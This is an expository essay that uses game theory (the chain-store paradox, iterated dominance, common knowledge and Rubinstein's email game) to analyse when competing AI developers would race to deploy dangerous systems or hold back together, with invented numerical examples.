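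Kydd later argued that tragic spirals, in which two states that want only security end up in conflict, probably make up a small share of real conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this needn't hold when players meet repeatedly and sometimes mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. If both sides know when a mistake has happened, two well-meaning players eventually learn to trust each other. But if only the observer knows what it saw, a player that sees an apparently hostile act can't tell whether its rival is hostile or reacting to an earlier act that the rival misread. Conflict can then become permanent, and it remains a substantial possibility even when mistakes are extremely rare.

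### A one-in-a-thousand chance of irrationality

In the running example, if q is 1 percent, A stops less than a tenth of a percentage point later than it would with no doubt. But *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that in a repeated game, even a doubt of 0.1 percent can completely change how the game goes.

Suppose a monopolist, such as a chain store, faces possible competitors in a series of markets, one after another. An entrant gains 1/2 if the store gives way, loses 1/2 if it fights, and gets 0 by staying out. Fighting costs the store 1 and giving way costs it nothing, but the store earns more than 1 in any market that nobody enters. The store has no reason to fight the last entrant, because there are no later ones to scare off, so the last entrant will come in whatever happened before. Fighting the second-to-last entrant therefore can't deter the last,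 so the store has no reason to fight that one either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because fighting early entrants to scare off later ones seems worthwhile.

Kreps and Wilson add a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store actually likes fighting. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight, because giving way once would reveal that it is ordinary. An entrant comes in only if it sees at least an even chance that the store will give way. If the store then fights, the probability that it is the kind that likes fighting at least doubles. Ten doublings from one in a thousand would push that probability above one, so entrants cannot keep testing the store for long. With more than ten markets left, they stay out, and the ordinary store keeps its monopoly without having to fight.

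If the store is also unsure about the entrant, both have a reputation to protect. They may fight round after round, each hoping that the other will give in, although both are almost certain to lose money in the meantime. Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with pointing out that a similar effect can survive even if every entrant knows that the store is ordinary, as long as they are not sure that the others know it.

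The incentive to imitate an irrational player doesn't carry over to a race in the assurance zone. The store profits from looking fierce because entrants respond by staying out, whereas a rival in the assurance zone responds to a reckless-looking firm by deploying, so a cautious firm there wants to look cautious. Bluffing would make sense if being beaten did a firm so little harm that each wanted to do the opposite of its rival, since a firm with a reckless reputation could then take the prize uncontested. The irrational type is still useful for modelling distrust, and Fudenberg and Koh borrow it for their race as a "crazy" rival that never stops.

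### "If we don't, someone less careful will"

AI developers use a version of this argument. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped an earlier pledge to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

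GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic still commits to some protections whatever its competitors do, including safeguards for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Other measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

We can test the argument as a claim about self-interest in the running example. Below the first threshold, a firm would deploy even if its rival were certain to wait, so the rival is not its reason for deploying. In the assurance zone, the argument holds only if q is above q*, which is 63 percent at p = 0.4 and 86 percent at p = 0.45. Above the second threshold, the argument fails even if the rival is certain to deploy.

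A has less reason to deploy its own system if B is less careful. Suppose A's system has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster and B's has a 70 percent chance. A's tolerable doubt rises from 63 percent to 77 percent, because B's system will probably ruin everyone whether or not A deploys, so A is less likely to survive to enjoy the prize.

The argument is much stronger if A's deployment would stop B from deploying at all. The chance of disaster is then 40 percent if A deploys and 0.7q if it waits, so deploying reduces the risk only if q is above 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent. But A also wants the prize and fears losing it, so deploying is in its own interest once q passes 12 percent. If q is between 12 and 57 percent, deploying benefits A but makes disaster more likely, even if A says it is deploying to keep the world safe.

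Even this version assumes that A's system is much safer. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes this, arguing that no team using anything like modern methods could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If the careful firm's system is almost as dangerous as the reckless firm's, deploying first makes disaster less likely only when the rival is almost certain to deploy.

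A firm can also easily use the wrong value of q. The relevant value is the probability that the rival will deploy if the firm holds back, which may be much lower than if the race continues. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but omitted the case in which neither did, and it recommended building.

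Evidence that the rival is racing only out of fear would therefore defeat the argument, even if the rival is racing hard. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did, but such statements are weak evidence because a reckless firm can say the same. Game theorists disagree about how much talk can achieve. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can make an arms race very unlikely if the chance of facing a player who always arms is small enough. Acharya and Ramsay found that talk often doesn't help when states are unsure about the situation they share, rather than about each other's preferences, and firms building AI are unsure about both.

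The rival's decision to delay a profitable release for safety reasons would be better evidence, particularly if a reckless firm in its position would have gone ahead. Proof that the rival cannot deploy soon would also reassure the leader, although the rival's progress may be hard to observe. A leader that is far enough ahead may not need either, as in the Subversion case that Roussel and colleagues describe.

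The hardest part of the argument to answer is that "someone" could be any rival. If a firm has ten rivals, each with an independent 10 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one will deploy is 65 percent. Proving that one of the ten will not deploy lowers it only to 61 percent.

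## How iterated dominance ends the race

A firm that fears its rivals can sometimes work out that they have no reason to deploy. If one firm would hold back whatever the others did, a second may not need to deploy in self-defence, and a third that knows this may not need to either. The race can unwind in this way until nobody deploys. The argument has four premises:

1. At least one firm does worse by deploying than by waiting, whatever the others do.
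2. Each firm is rational, meaning that it chooses whatever gives it the highest expected payoff.
3. The firms know each other's payoffs and know that the others are rational. They also know that the others know this, to as many levels as the argument has steps.
4. The remaining firms would deploy only out of fear that others will.

### Two firms, two rounds

Suppose the danger level in the running example is 0.4, but firm A would lose 3 instead of 2 in a disaster, perhaps because it has other businesses at stake. A's thresholds fall to 1/4 and 1/3, so the danger is above both. B's thresholds are still 1/3 and 1/2, so B is in the assurance zone. The table gives A's payoff first.

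| | B waits | B deploys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 0, 0 | −1.8, −0.2 |
| A deploys | −0.6, −1.4 | −1.92, −1.28 |

A does better by waiting whether B waits (0 against −0.6) or deploys (−1.8 against −1.92), so we can delete the bottom row. B would have deployed if it expected A to, but in the remaining row B gets 0 by waiting and −0.2 by deploying, so both firms wait.

A doesn't need to know anything about B, but B needs to know that A is rational and has the payoffs shown, which includes knowing how dangerous A thinks the technology is. B can be quite unsure of this, though. Its tolerable doubt at this danger level is 63 percent, so it should wait even if it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A will deploy.

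### What rationality rules out

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what follows from the players' rationality and what they know, without assuming that they will reach an equilibrium. They concluded that a player can choose any rationalizable action. An action is rationalizable if the player can justify it by a belief about what the others will do, justify that belief by what the others might believe, and so on without end, never supposing that anyone acts irrationally.

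In the game above, B can justify deploying only by expecting A to deploy. But no belief about B would make deploying A's best choice, so B cannot expect A to deploy if B believes A is rational. In a two-player game, the rationalizable actions are exactly those that survive iterated deletion of dominated actions, where an action also counts as dominated if some random mixture of other actions always does better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, players who are rational and commonly believe that they are will choose only actions that survive the deletions, a closely related result that some call the fundamental theorem of the field.

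### A chain of four firms

With more firms, the argument takes more steps. Suppose there are four firms, A to D, again with invented numbers. Each rival that deploys raises a firm's gain from deploying by 1, because the firm has more to lose by being left behind. Deploying also brings a fixed loss, which is 3.5 for A, 2.5 for B, 1.5 for C and 0.5 for D. So A never deploys, B deploys only if all three others would, C only if at least two would, and D only if at least one would.

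B, C and D would each deploy if they expected all their rivals to. But A won't deploy, and B would deploy only if all three rivals did, so B waits. C would deploy only if two rivals did, and now only D might, so C waits too. D then has no reason to deploy, because none of its rivals will.

| Firm | Deploys only if | Round in which we can delete deploying | What the firm must know about the others |
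| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Never | 1 | Nothing |
| B | All three others would | 2 | A is rational |
| C | At least two others would | 3 | A and B are rational, and B knows that A is |
| D | At least one other would | 4 | A, B and C are rational, B knows that A is, and C knows everything in the row above |

D therefore has to know that C knows that B knows A's payoffs and that A is rational. The argument needs only three levels of knowledge here, or n − 1 in a chain of n firms, so common knowledge, which includes every level, would be more than enough. Even three levels may be hard to reach, because firms can exchange many assurances and still be unsure what the others know. D, the firm most willing to deploy, also has to do the longest reasoning.

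### A reckless firm reverses the chain

Now suppose A is reckless and will deploy whatever happens, and everything else is the same. D deploys because one rival will. C can then be sure that two rivals, A and D, will deploy, so it deploys too. B now faces three rivals that will deploy, so it also deploys. All four firms deploy, although B, C and D have the same payoffs as before and would all have waited if A had.

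A small change in what the firms believe about A can change the outcome just as sharply. Suppose B, C and D all think A is reckless with probability r, and this is common knowledge. Each of them then deploys if the average number of rivals it expects to deploy is greater than its cost. If r is below one half, B expects at most 2 + r rivals to deploy, which is less than its cost of 2.5, so it waits. C then expects at most 1 + r and D expects r, so they wait too. If r is above one half, D deploys because r is more than its cost of 0.5. C then expects at least 1 + r rivals to deploy, and B expects 2 + r, so they deploy too.

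*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows the same sensitivity in a model of riots. Each person joins once enough others have, and "instigators" will riot alone. In a crowd of 100 where one person needs nobody else, one needs one other, one needs two, and so on up to 99, everyone ends up rioting. If we replace the person who needs one other with somebody who needs two, the instigator riots alone. Granovetter's rioters can see who has already joined, whereas the four firms have to work out in advance what the others will do.

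The firms in the chain also know which of them might be reckless. In their 2004 model of an arms race, Baliga and Sjöström showed that a small chance of recklessness on either side can be enough. Suppose two firms each tolerate some level of doubt about whether the other will wait. Neither can see the other's level, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and each firm also has a 2 percent chance of being reckless. A firm that tolerates less than 2 percent doubt will deploy. This raises the chance that a rival deploys to about 4 percent, so a firm that tolerates less than 4 percent will deploy too. The process continues until both firms deploy for certain, although each had a 98 percent chance of being a firm that would have waited if it were sure the other would.

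Baliga and Sjöström (2009) point out in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* that a few firms that would never deploy can start a spiral in the opposite direction. If we add a 2 percent chance that a firm will never deploy, the two spirals meet where each firm deploys with probability one half. If 3 percent of firms would never deploy and 1 percent are reckless, the probability falls to a quarter. Cautious firms can therefore greatly affect the outcome even when they are rare, as long as the others know roughly how common they are.

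### Permitting restraint and forcing it

If every firm is in the assurance zone, neither action is dominated, so neither can be deleted. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) includes the standard result that deleting dominated actions never removes an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. Joint deployment is such an equilibrium, so it survives no matter how much the firms know about each other.

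Suppose the danger level is 0.4 in the original example, where both firms lose 2 in a disaster, and this is common knowledge. A can still deploy because it expects B to, believing that B expects A to, and so on. Both firms are rational and correct about the technology, but their expectations still might not match. A might deploy because it expects B to, while B waits because it expects A to wait. A would then get −0.2 and B would get −1.4.

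Common knowledge of the danger therefore permits restraint in the assurance zone but doesn't force it. Baliga and Sjöström emphasize that restraint is possible, since if both players know they are in an assurance game, it isn't clear why they couldn't simply refrain from arming. The same distinction between permitting restraint and forcing it separates the Trust and Safe Harmony cases that Roussel and colleagues describe.

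An agreement might settle which equilibrium the firms expect. Bernheim argues that players who agree on an equilibrium will probably keep to it, even if nobody can enforce the agreement, because each will expect the others to. The game theorist Robert Aumann was more sceptical that such agreements would hold in assurance games. In the running example, A is better off if B waits, whether or not A plans to deploy, so A would promise to wait in either case, and B learns little from the promise.

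One firm that will never deploy isn't always enough either. Suppose that in the four-firm chain, C would deploy if just one other firm did. We can still rule out A and then B, but C and D are left in an assurance game, each willing to deploy if the other does.

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, studied games in which each player has more reason to act when others do, including models of arms races and R&D competition. In these games, iterated deletion removes every strategy outside the range between the lowest and highest equilibria. It therefore rules out deployment for every firm in the four-firm race if there is no group of firms whose members would each deploy if the rest of the group did. The original chain has no such group, but C and D form one in the altered version.

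The argument also fails to start if the systems share every fatal flaw, as in Tan's model. No firm then has a second threshold, so danger alone never makes deploying a dominated action. Something else would have to rule out deployment for at least one firm, such as a legal penalty that outweighs the prize or an inability to build the system.

### When deploying is only weakly dominated

The deletions so far have removed strictly dominated actions, which do worse than an alternative in every case. A weakly dominated action does worse than an alternative in at least one case and never does better. In the running example, deploying is weakly dominated when the danger level is exactly 1/2. A loses 0.5 by deploying alone, but if B deploys, A gets −1.5 whatever it does.

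When deployment is certain to cause a disaster, joint deployment becomes an equilibrium again, although it isn't one at a danger level of 0.9. Once B deploys, A will lose 2 whether or not it deploys, so deploying too doesn't make A any worse off.

Bernheim notes that choosing a weakly dominated action isn't strictly irrational, because a player who is certain what the others will do may lose nothing by it. But he thinks such certainty is implausible. If A sees even a tiny chance that B will wait, A should wait too. An equilibrium in which both firms knowingly deploy a system that is sure to ruin them is therefore very fragile.

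Deleting weakly dominated actions is less reliable than deleting strictly dominated ones. The order of deletion can change the result, which never happens with strict dominance in games like these. The reasoning can also undermine itself. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Samuelson (1992), Ann rules out an option only because Bob might make a particular move. Once Bob knows she has ruled it out, he has no reason to make that move, so she no longer has a reason to rule it out. The race avoids this problem because if A waits on the chance that B might wait, B has a good reason to wait, which justifies A's caution.

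### Backward induction

Backward induction also rules out actions step by step, working from the last decision to the first, as in the chain-store paradox. It applies when players move in sequence and see earlier moves. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sequential game, a first mover that knows its rival is cautious will wait, because the rival will copy it. Backward induction therefore removes joint deployment in an assurance game, which iterated dominance can't do when the firms choose at the same time.

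In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh apply this reasoning to two firms, each of which advances its own technology until it decides to stop for good. Continuing raises a firm's future profits by some percentage but risks ending them. The key date is when that risk rises to equal the percentage gain the firm would make if its rival's technology stood still.

Suppose one firm stops at that date. The other could now pull ahead unopposed, but even that is no longer worth the risk, so it stops as well. The first firm can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the race rather than hand it to its rival. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium, both firms have stopped by that date, and note that the argument extends to more than two firms. The argument depends on each firm seeing at once that another has stopped.

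Backward induction also makes it unclear what a player should believe after an unexpected move. Suppose it implies that a firm should have stopped in May, but in June the firm is still racing. Its rival could treat this as a slip or conclude that the firm is reckless. Bicchieri and Reny argued that common knowledge of rationality breaks down here, because the players are in a situation that they knew rational players would never reach. Aumann and others have defended backward induction, and one version of the defence requires only that players expect everyone to be rational from then on, whatever happened earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that this becomes harder to believe if the surprises continue. The problem does not arise when the firms choose once and at the same time, because there are no earlier moves to interpret.

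### How many steps can real firms take?

One objection is that people don't reason through chains this long. Subjects in laboratory games often stop after a step or two. Bernheim proved that players who check their beliefs to enough levels will choose something close to a rationalizable action, but he thought real players were unlikely to check that many levels.

Some versions of the argument have a serious problem because they depend on firms reasoning through many steps. In the example with a 2 percent chance of recklessness, ten steps of reasoning raise the chance that a firm deploys to only 18 percent, and even a hundred steps raise it to only 87 percent. Firms that reason for only a few steps might therefore avoid a race that perfectly rational firms would enter.

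Firms can need much less reasoning to hold back. If the danger is above every firm's second threshold, no firm has to think about the others. In the two-firm example, B only has to see that deploying would be bad for A. Rising danger can also shorten a longer chain of reasoning. If B, like A, would never deploy, D only has to think about what C knows about A and B.

The firms don't have to be certain of each other either. In the four-firm chain, D waits as long as it thinks each of the others has less than about a 17 percent chance of deploying. The limit is 50 percent for C and 83 percent for B. D could therefore rely on other evidence that its rivals are holding back, without reconstructing their reasoning. If D fails to follow the reasoning and deploys anyway, B and C still have no reason to follow, because one rival's deployment isn't enough to make deploying the better choice for either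 of them.

Firms might also reach the same outcome by trial and error. Bernheim showed that players who respond to what the others did last time end up at or near rationalizable choices. Suppose all four firms are preparing to deploy, and each month they revise their plans in response to the others' plans from the month before. A drops out in the first month, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth, without any of them thinking about what the others know. This works when firms can see each other's plans and still change their own, but a firm that has already deployed a dangerous system may not get another month to adjust.

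## Common knowledge, and why many confirmations can fall short of it

Firms that want to stop racing can tell each other what they know about the danger, confirm that the message arrived, confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each message adds one level of the knowledge that the four-firm chain needed. But in some games, firms are just as likely to race after a hundred confirmations as after none, and a single message with no reply works better.

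### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Suppose tests put the danger level at 0.4. If only firm A has seen the results, the danger is private knowledge. If firm B has seen them too, the danger is mutual knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, but each firm might still think it is the only one that knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) defines each higher level of mutual knowledge in terms of the one below it. K¹(E) means that everyone knows E. Second-order mutual knowledge, K²(E), means that everyone knows K¹(E), and in general Kᵐ(E) means that everyone knows Kᵐ⁻¹(E). E is common knowledge if Kᵐ(E) is true for every m.

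In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) gave the idea a mathematical form that lets us check all the levels at once. Start with the actual state of the world and add every state that A can't rule out. Then add every state that B couldn't rule out if one of those were the actual state, and keep alternating between A and B until there are no new states to add. E is common knowledge if and only if it is true in every state on the list, including those that took many steps to reach.

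Aumann used this definition to prove that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. So if A puts the probability of danger at 0.4 and B puts it at 0.3, and both estimates are common knowledge, A and B can't have started from the same priors and reasoned correctly from what they learned. If they had, each would have treated the other's estimate as evidence and revised its own.

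Nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs about other people's beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis, who introduced the term "common knowledge" in *Convention* (1969), avoided this problem by asking what people have reason to believe, whether or not they have thought it through. He showed that a suitable public event can supply these reasons at every level. Everyone must have reason to believe that the event happened, and the event must give everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it happened. It must also indicate the fact to everyone, and people must know that the others reason as they do.

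Suppose the heads of both firms are watching a demonstration when the system fails dangerously. Each can see the other watching, so each has reason to believe that the other saw the failure, that the other knows they both saw it, and so on.

A regulator that briefs the firms separately creates only mutual knowledge, and each further round of calls adds only one level. If it calls each firm again to say that the other has been briefed, it creates second-order mutual knowledge. But A still doesn't know that B received a second call, so A doesn't know whether B knows that A knows.

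A public announcement can change what people do even if they all already know its content. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, some of the people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each person can see every face but her own. Suppose two are messy. Everyone can then see at least one messy face, but nobody knows whether her own is clean. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy person has wiped her face.

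Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner then realizes that if her own face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces and reached for a napkin, so both wipe their faces at the second ring. They couldn't have worked this out before the announcement, because neither was sure that the other knew anyone was messy.

### The email game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed how far many levels of knowledge can fall short of common knowledge. Its example is closely related to an older puzzle in which two generals can win only by attacking together, but their messengers may not get through. The running example has the same structure.

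Suppose the danger level is equally likely to be 0.25, where each firm deploys no matter what its rival does, or 0.35, where each prefers to wait if its rival waits. Only A learns which it is. If it is 0.25, A sends nothing. If it is 0.35, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does, on average after 99 have arrived. Each firm then decides whether to deploy, knowing how many messages it has received but not whether its own last message arrived.

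If the danger is 0.25, A deploys. If B receives no messages, it is 99 percent sure the danger is 0.25, so it deploys too.

Suppose A knows that the danger is 0.35 but has received no confirmation. Either its message got lost, which had a 1 percent chance, or the message arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99 percent chance. The chance that B received nothing is therefore 1/1.99, or slightly over 50 percent, and in that case B will deploy. A's tolerable doubt at this danger level is only about 20 percent, so A deploys, even if it thinks that B would wait after receiving a message.

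If B has received one message but no reply to its confirmation, the chance that the confirmation got lost is slightly over 50 percent, and in that case A will deploy for the reason just given. So B deploys as well. The same argument applies after two or more messages, because each firm always thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message got lost. Both firms therefore deploy however many messages arrive.

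When the danger is 0.35, there is a 99 percent chance that both firms know it. Both would prefer to wait together, and after a long exchange of confirmations, each knows this about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. Yet each firm's expected payoff is still −1.155, compared with 0 if both waited.

The result holds even if the lower danger level is unlikely. When B hears nothing, it gains 0.375 by deploying if the danger is 0.25 and loses at most 0.05 if the danger is 0.35. With these numbers, both firms always deploy as long as the initial probability of the lower level is more than about 1 in 750. Even after fifty messages, when both firms know that the danger isn't 0.25, that possibility still determines what they do.

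If the higher danger level is 0.40 instead of 0.35, the argument fails. B still deploys if it hears nothing, and A still thinks there is a slightly better than even chance that an unconfirmed message was lost. But A can now tolerate about 63 percent doubt, so it should wait if it expects B to wait after receiving the message. B should wait after receiving the message if it expects A to wait. There is therefore an equilibrium in which A waits whenever the danger is 0.40 and B waits after a single message, and coordination fails only if that first message is lost.

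The change comes at a danger level of about 0.382, where tolerable doubt is one half. The firms lack common knowledge above and below that level, but above it their remaining doubt is tolerable, although joint deployment is still an equilibrium there.

### Why one message can work better than a hundred

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, point out that the players in this game would be foolish to communicate in this way. Suppose A sends one message when the danger is 0.35, and B has no way to reply. A is 99 percent sure that the message arrived, and the remaining 1 percent doubt is well within what it can tolerate, so it can wait. B can wait too if the message arrives. A system of endless confirmations would make this restraint impossible at the same danger level.

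Confirmations do harm here because a missing reply alarms a firm only if it was expecting one. In the email game, a firm whose first message goes unanswered deploys. Its rival can't rule this out, so it deploys too. The same reasoning makes even firms that have received many replies fear that their rivals will deploy.

Morris and Shin attribute the failure to the players having different objectives and being unable to commit themselves before the messages go out. A binding agreement signed in advance could require A to wait whenever the danger is 0.35 and B to wait if it receives at least one message. If the danger turned out to be 0.35, A's expected payoff would then be −0.0135 and B's −0.0005, instead of −1.155 each. If the agreement weren't binding, A would want to break it whenever B's confirmation failed to arrive.

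Separate briefings can also be enough. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. In the running example, a regulator could send each firm its own warning when the danger is 0.35, and each warning would have a 1 percent chance of getting lost. A firm that received its warning would be 99 percent sure that its rival had received one too, so both could wait. Both could still wait at a loss rate of up to about 20 percent, but each firm would have to know that the regulator was writing to both.

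Meetings can have the same weakness as emails if no meeting includes every firm. According to *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. A series of bilateral talks may therefore achieve less than a single meeting that all the firms attend.

Even perfectly reliable messages can fail to create common knowledge if nobody knows exactly when they arrive. Morris and Shin give an example with two generals, which we can adapt to two firms that are already racing. Firm A sends firm B a message about the danger, which is equally likely to arrive at once or a day later. Each firm would like to pause with its rival, but it loses more from a day of pausing alone than it gains from a day of pausing together.

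Suppose B plans to pause ten days after it receives the message. Ten days after sending it, A thinks there is only an even chance that B has paused, so A keeps racing until day eleven. But if A plans to pause eleven days after sending the message, B doesn't want to pause until eleven days after receiving it. A then prefers to wait until day twelve. No pair of dates suits both firms, so neither ever pauses.

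### How close to common knowledge is close enough?

Counting levels of knowledge is a poor way to measure how close the firms are to common knowledge. Monderer and Samet (1989) proposed a better one in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. For a given level of confidence p (not the danger level), a fact is common p-belief if everyone is at least that sure of it, everyone is at least that sure that the others are, and so on through every level. When p is 1, common p-belief is essentially common knowledge.

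With a 1 percent loss rate, a single unconfirmed message makes the danger common 0.99-belief if it arrives. In the email game, the first message to arrive makes the danger only common 0.497-belief, and later messages don't raise that number. Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge, but each firm still thinks its own last message is almost as likely to have arrived as to have been lost.

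How much common belief the firms need depends on their tolerable doubt. If a firm can tolerate a 20 percent chance that its rival will deploy, it must be at least 80 percent confident that its rival will wait. The table shows whether each way of communicating allows an equilibrium in which both firms wait once the first message has arrived.

| Danger level | Common belief needed | Endless confirmations (0.497) | One unconfirmed message (0.99) |
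| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.334 | 0.991 | No | No |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.14 | Yes | Yes |

Morris and Shin explain that this holds widely. If each player in a finite game strictly prefers to keep to an equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, the equilibrium survives when the payoffs are only common p-belief, for some p below 1. But just above the first threshold, p must be so close to 1 that even quite reliable communication may not be enough.

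If the required p is below one half, the way the firms communicate matters much less. Morris and Shin cite a result by Kajii and Morris for players who start from the same priors. If an event has a prior probability of 1 − δ, it is common p-belief with probability at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

At a danger level of 0.40, the required p is 0.375, so this becomes 1 − 2.5δ. If there is a 96 percent chance that the danger will be 0.40 and that both firms will know it, there is an equilibrium in which both wait with a probability of at least 90 percent, however they learned about the danger. At 0.35 there is no such guarantee, and in the email game restraint can be impossible even when it is almost certain that both firms know the danger.

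Common p-belief is less useful when the players have a continuous range of choices. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two people want to meet on a long street, preferably at one end in dry weather and the other in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is almost always right.

We can replace the places on the street with speeds of development. Suppose each firm wants its rival to go slowly when the danger is high, but chooses its own speed only to match its rival's. A observes the danger, and B has a report that is wrong 1 percent of the time. Because A isn't quite sure which report B has, the gap between A's high-danger and low-danger speeds is only 98 percent of the gap between B's. B is equally unsure what A observed, so B's gap is only 98 percent of A's. Both can be true only if both gaps are zero, so neither firm can respond to the danger at all.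 Real firms also have other reasons to care about their own speed, which would let them respond to some extent.

### A bubble that everyone knows about

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a market in which people learn the same fact at different times. Over-optimistic investors push up the price of shares at a rate g, faster than the interest rate r. At a random date, the price starts to rise above what the shares are worth. Professional traders discover this one after another over a period of length η, and none knows whether she is among the first or the last to find out.

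The bubble bursts once a fraction κ of the traders have sold. If too few sell, it bursts when it reaches its maximum size. A trader does best by selling just before the crash, because she misses some of the growth if she sells earlier and loses what the bubble had added to her shares if she sells later.

She should therefore hold her shares until the risk of a crash, multiplied by the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out, equals the extra growth, g − r. If a crash would halve the price and the extra growth is 20 percent a year, she sells when the risk reaches 40 percent a year.

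*Bubbles and Crashes*, Levin's (2006) lecture notes on the model, explains why the bubble could never grow if its starting date were common knowledge. Every trader would know the last possible date for the crash and try to sell just before it. That would bring the crash forward, so they would all try to sell before the new date, and they would keep undercutting each other as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

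When traders find out at different times, the undercutting loses force. An earlier crash would catch the bubble while it was smaller, so a trader would lose less by staying in too long. At some point it is worth taking the risk. Abreu and Brunnermeier prove that the traders never burst the bubble themselves if

λ / (1 − e^(−ληκ)) ≤ (g − r) / β,

where λ is the rate at which bubbles begin and β is the largest share of the price that the bubble can reach. The left side is the risk of a crash that a trader would face when selling if the traders' own sales were going to cause it. The right side is the risk that would make selling worthwhile when the bubble is at its largest. The condition is easier to meet if the news takes longer to spread, if more traders have to sell, or if the price is growing faster.

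Suppose the extra growth is 20 percent a year, bubbles begin at a rate of 5 percent a year, and the traders find out over four years. The bubble will burst by itself after five years, when it makes up 63 percent of the price. If 90 percent of the traders have to sell to burst it sooner, the left side is about 0.30 and the right side about 0.32, so they never do. Each trader sells about 19 months after finding out. Everyone knows about the bubble by the end of the fourth year, but it lasts for the full five, by which time 86 percent of the traders have sold. (These numbers are invented.)

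If sales by only half of the traders were enough to burst the bubble, the condition would fail and they would burst it after about 2.4 years. Even then, the bubble would last almost five months after enough of them knew about it to end it.

In the first case, everyone knows about the bubble after four years, but it would take eight years for everyone to know that everyone knew, and the bubble would burst before then. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed a large fund that stayed in internet stocks although he knew they were overvalued: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Another large fund refused to buy technology stocks, but it closed because its returns couldn't keep up.

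A public event can end the bubble even if it reveals nothing about what the shares are worth. In an extended version of the model, unexpected events occur from time to time, and traders who have known about the bubble for long enough may all treat such an event as a signal to sell. If enough of them sell, the bubble bursts. If not, everyone learns that the bubble began fairly recently, and even traders who had sold earlier buy back in, which strengthens the bubble for a while.

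The event has to be a surprise, because one that traders anticipate has no effect. Traders also have to agree on which events count as signals. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that trade figures moved the market in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s traders ignored them and reacted to statements by Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank. There is also an equilibrium in which traders ignore every such event.

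### From bubbles to races

Abreu and Brunnermeier suggest their model might help in studying investment in research and development. Firms in a race could discover the danger one after another, with none of them sure how many others had noticed. Every firm might know about the danger long before any was confident that the others did. A public accident could then lead them to stop together, even if they learned nothing new about the technology from it.

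A trader, however, wants to leave just before the others, and she profits while they stay in. A firm in the assurance zone wants to stop when its rivals stop, and it loses if they carry on without it. Delay benefits the traders as a group because their profits come from the over-optimistic investors, but it leaves all the firms worse off.

Common knowledge has a stronger effect on a bubble than on a race. If the traders had common knowledge of when the bubble began, competition between them would end it at once. Common knowledge that the danger was 0.4 would make it possible for firms to stop, but not certain that they would. After a failed attempt to stop, traders buy back in because they learn that a crash isn't close, whereas a firm that paused alone resumes because it learns that its rivals are still racing.

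Selling shares is in some ways more like deploying a system than holding one back, because traders want to move late but before their rivals, as do the firms in Fudenberg and Tirole's preemption game. Uncertainty about a rival's timing delays selling in a bubble, and it might also delay deployment in such a game. In the assurance zone, however, uncertainty about whether the rival will stop makes deployment more likely.

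## Where the race stops when each player has a private estimate of the danger

All firms learn of a public accident at once, but they learn much of what they know about danger from their own tests. Two teams testing similar systems will rarely get exactly the same estimate, and neither will know precisely what the other found. Even tiny differences of this kind mean that the danger level is no longer common knowledge. They also allow iterated dominance to eliminate actions inside the assurance zone, where it previously couldn't eliminate either one.

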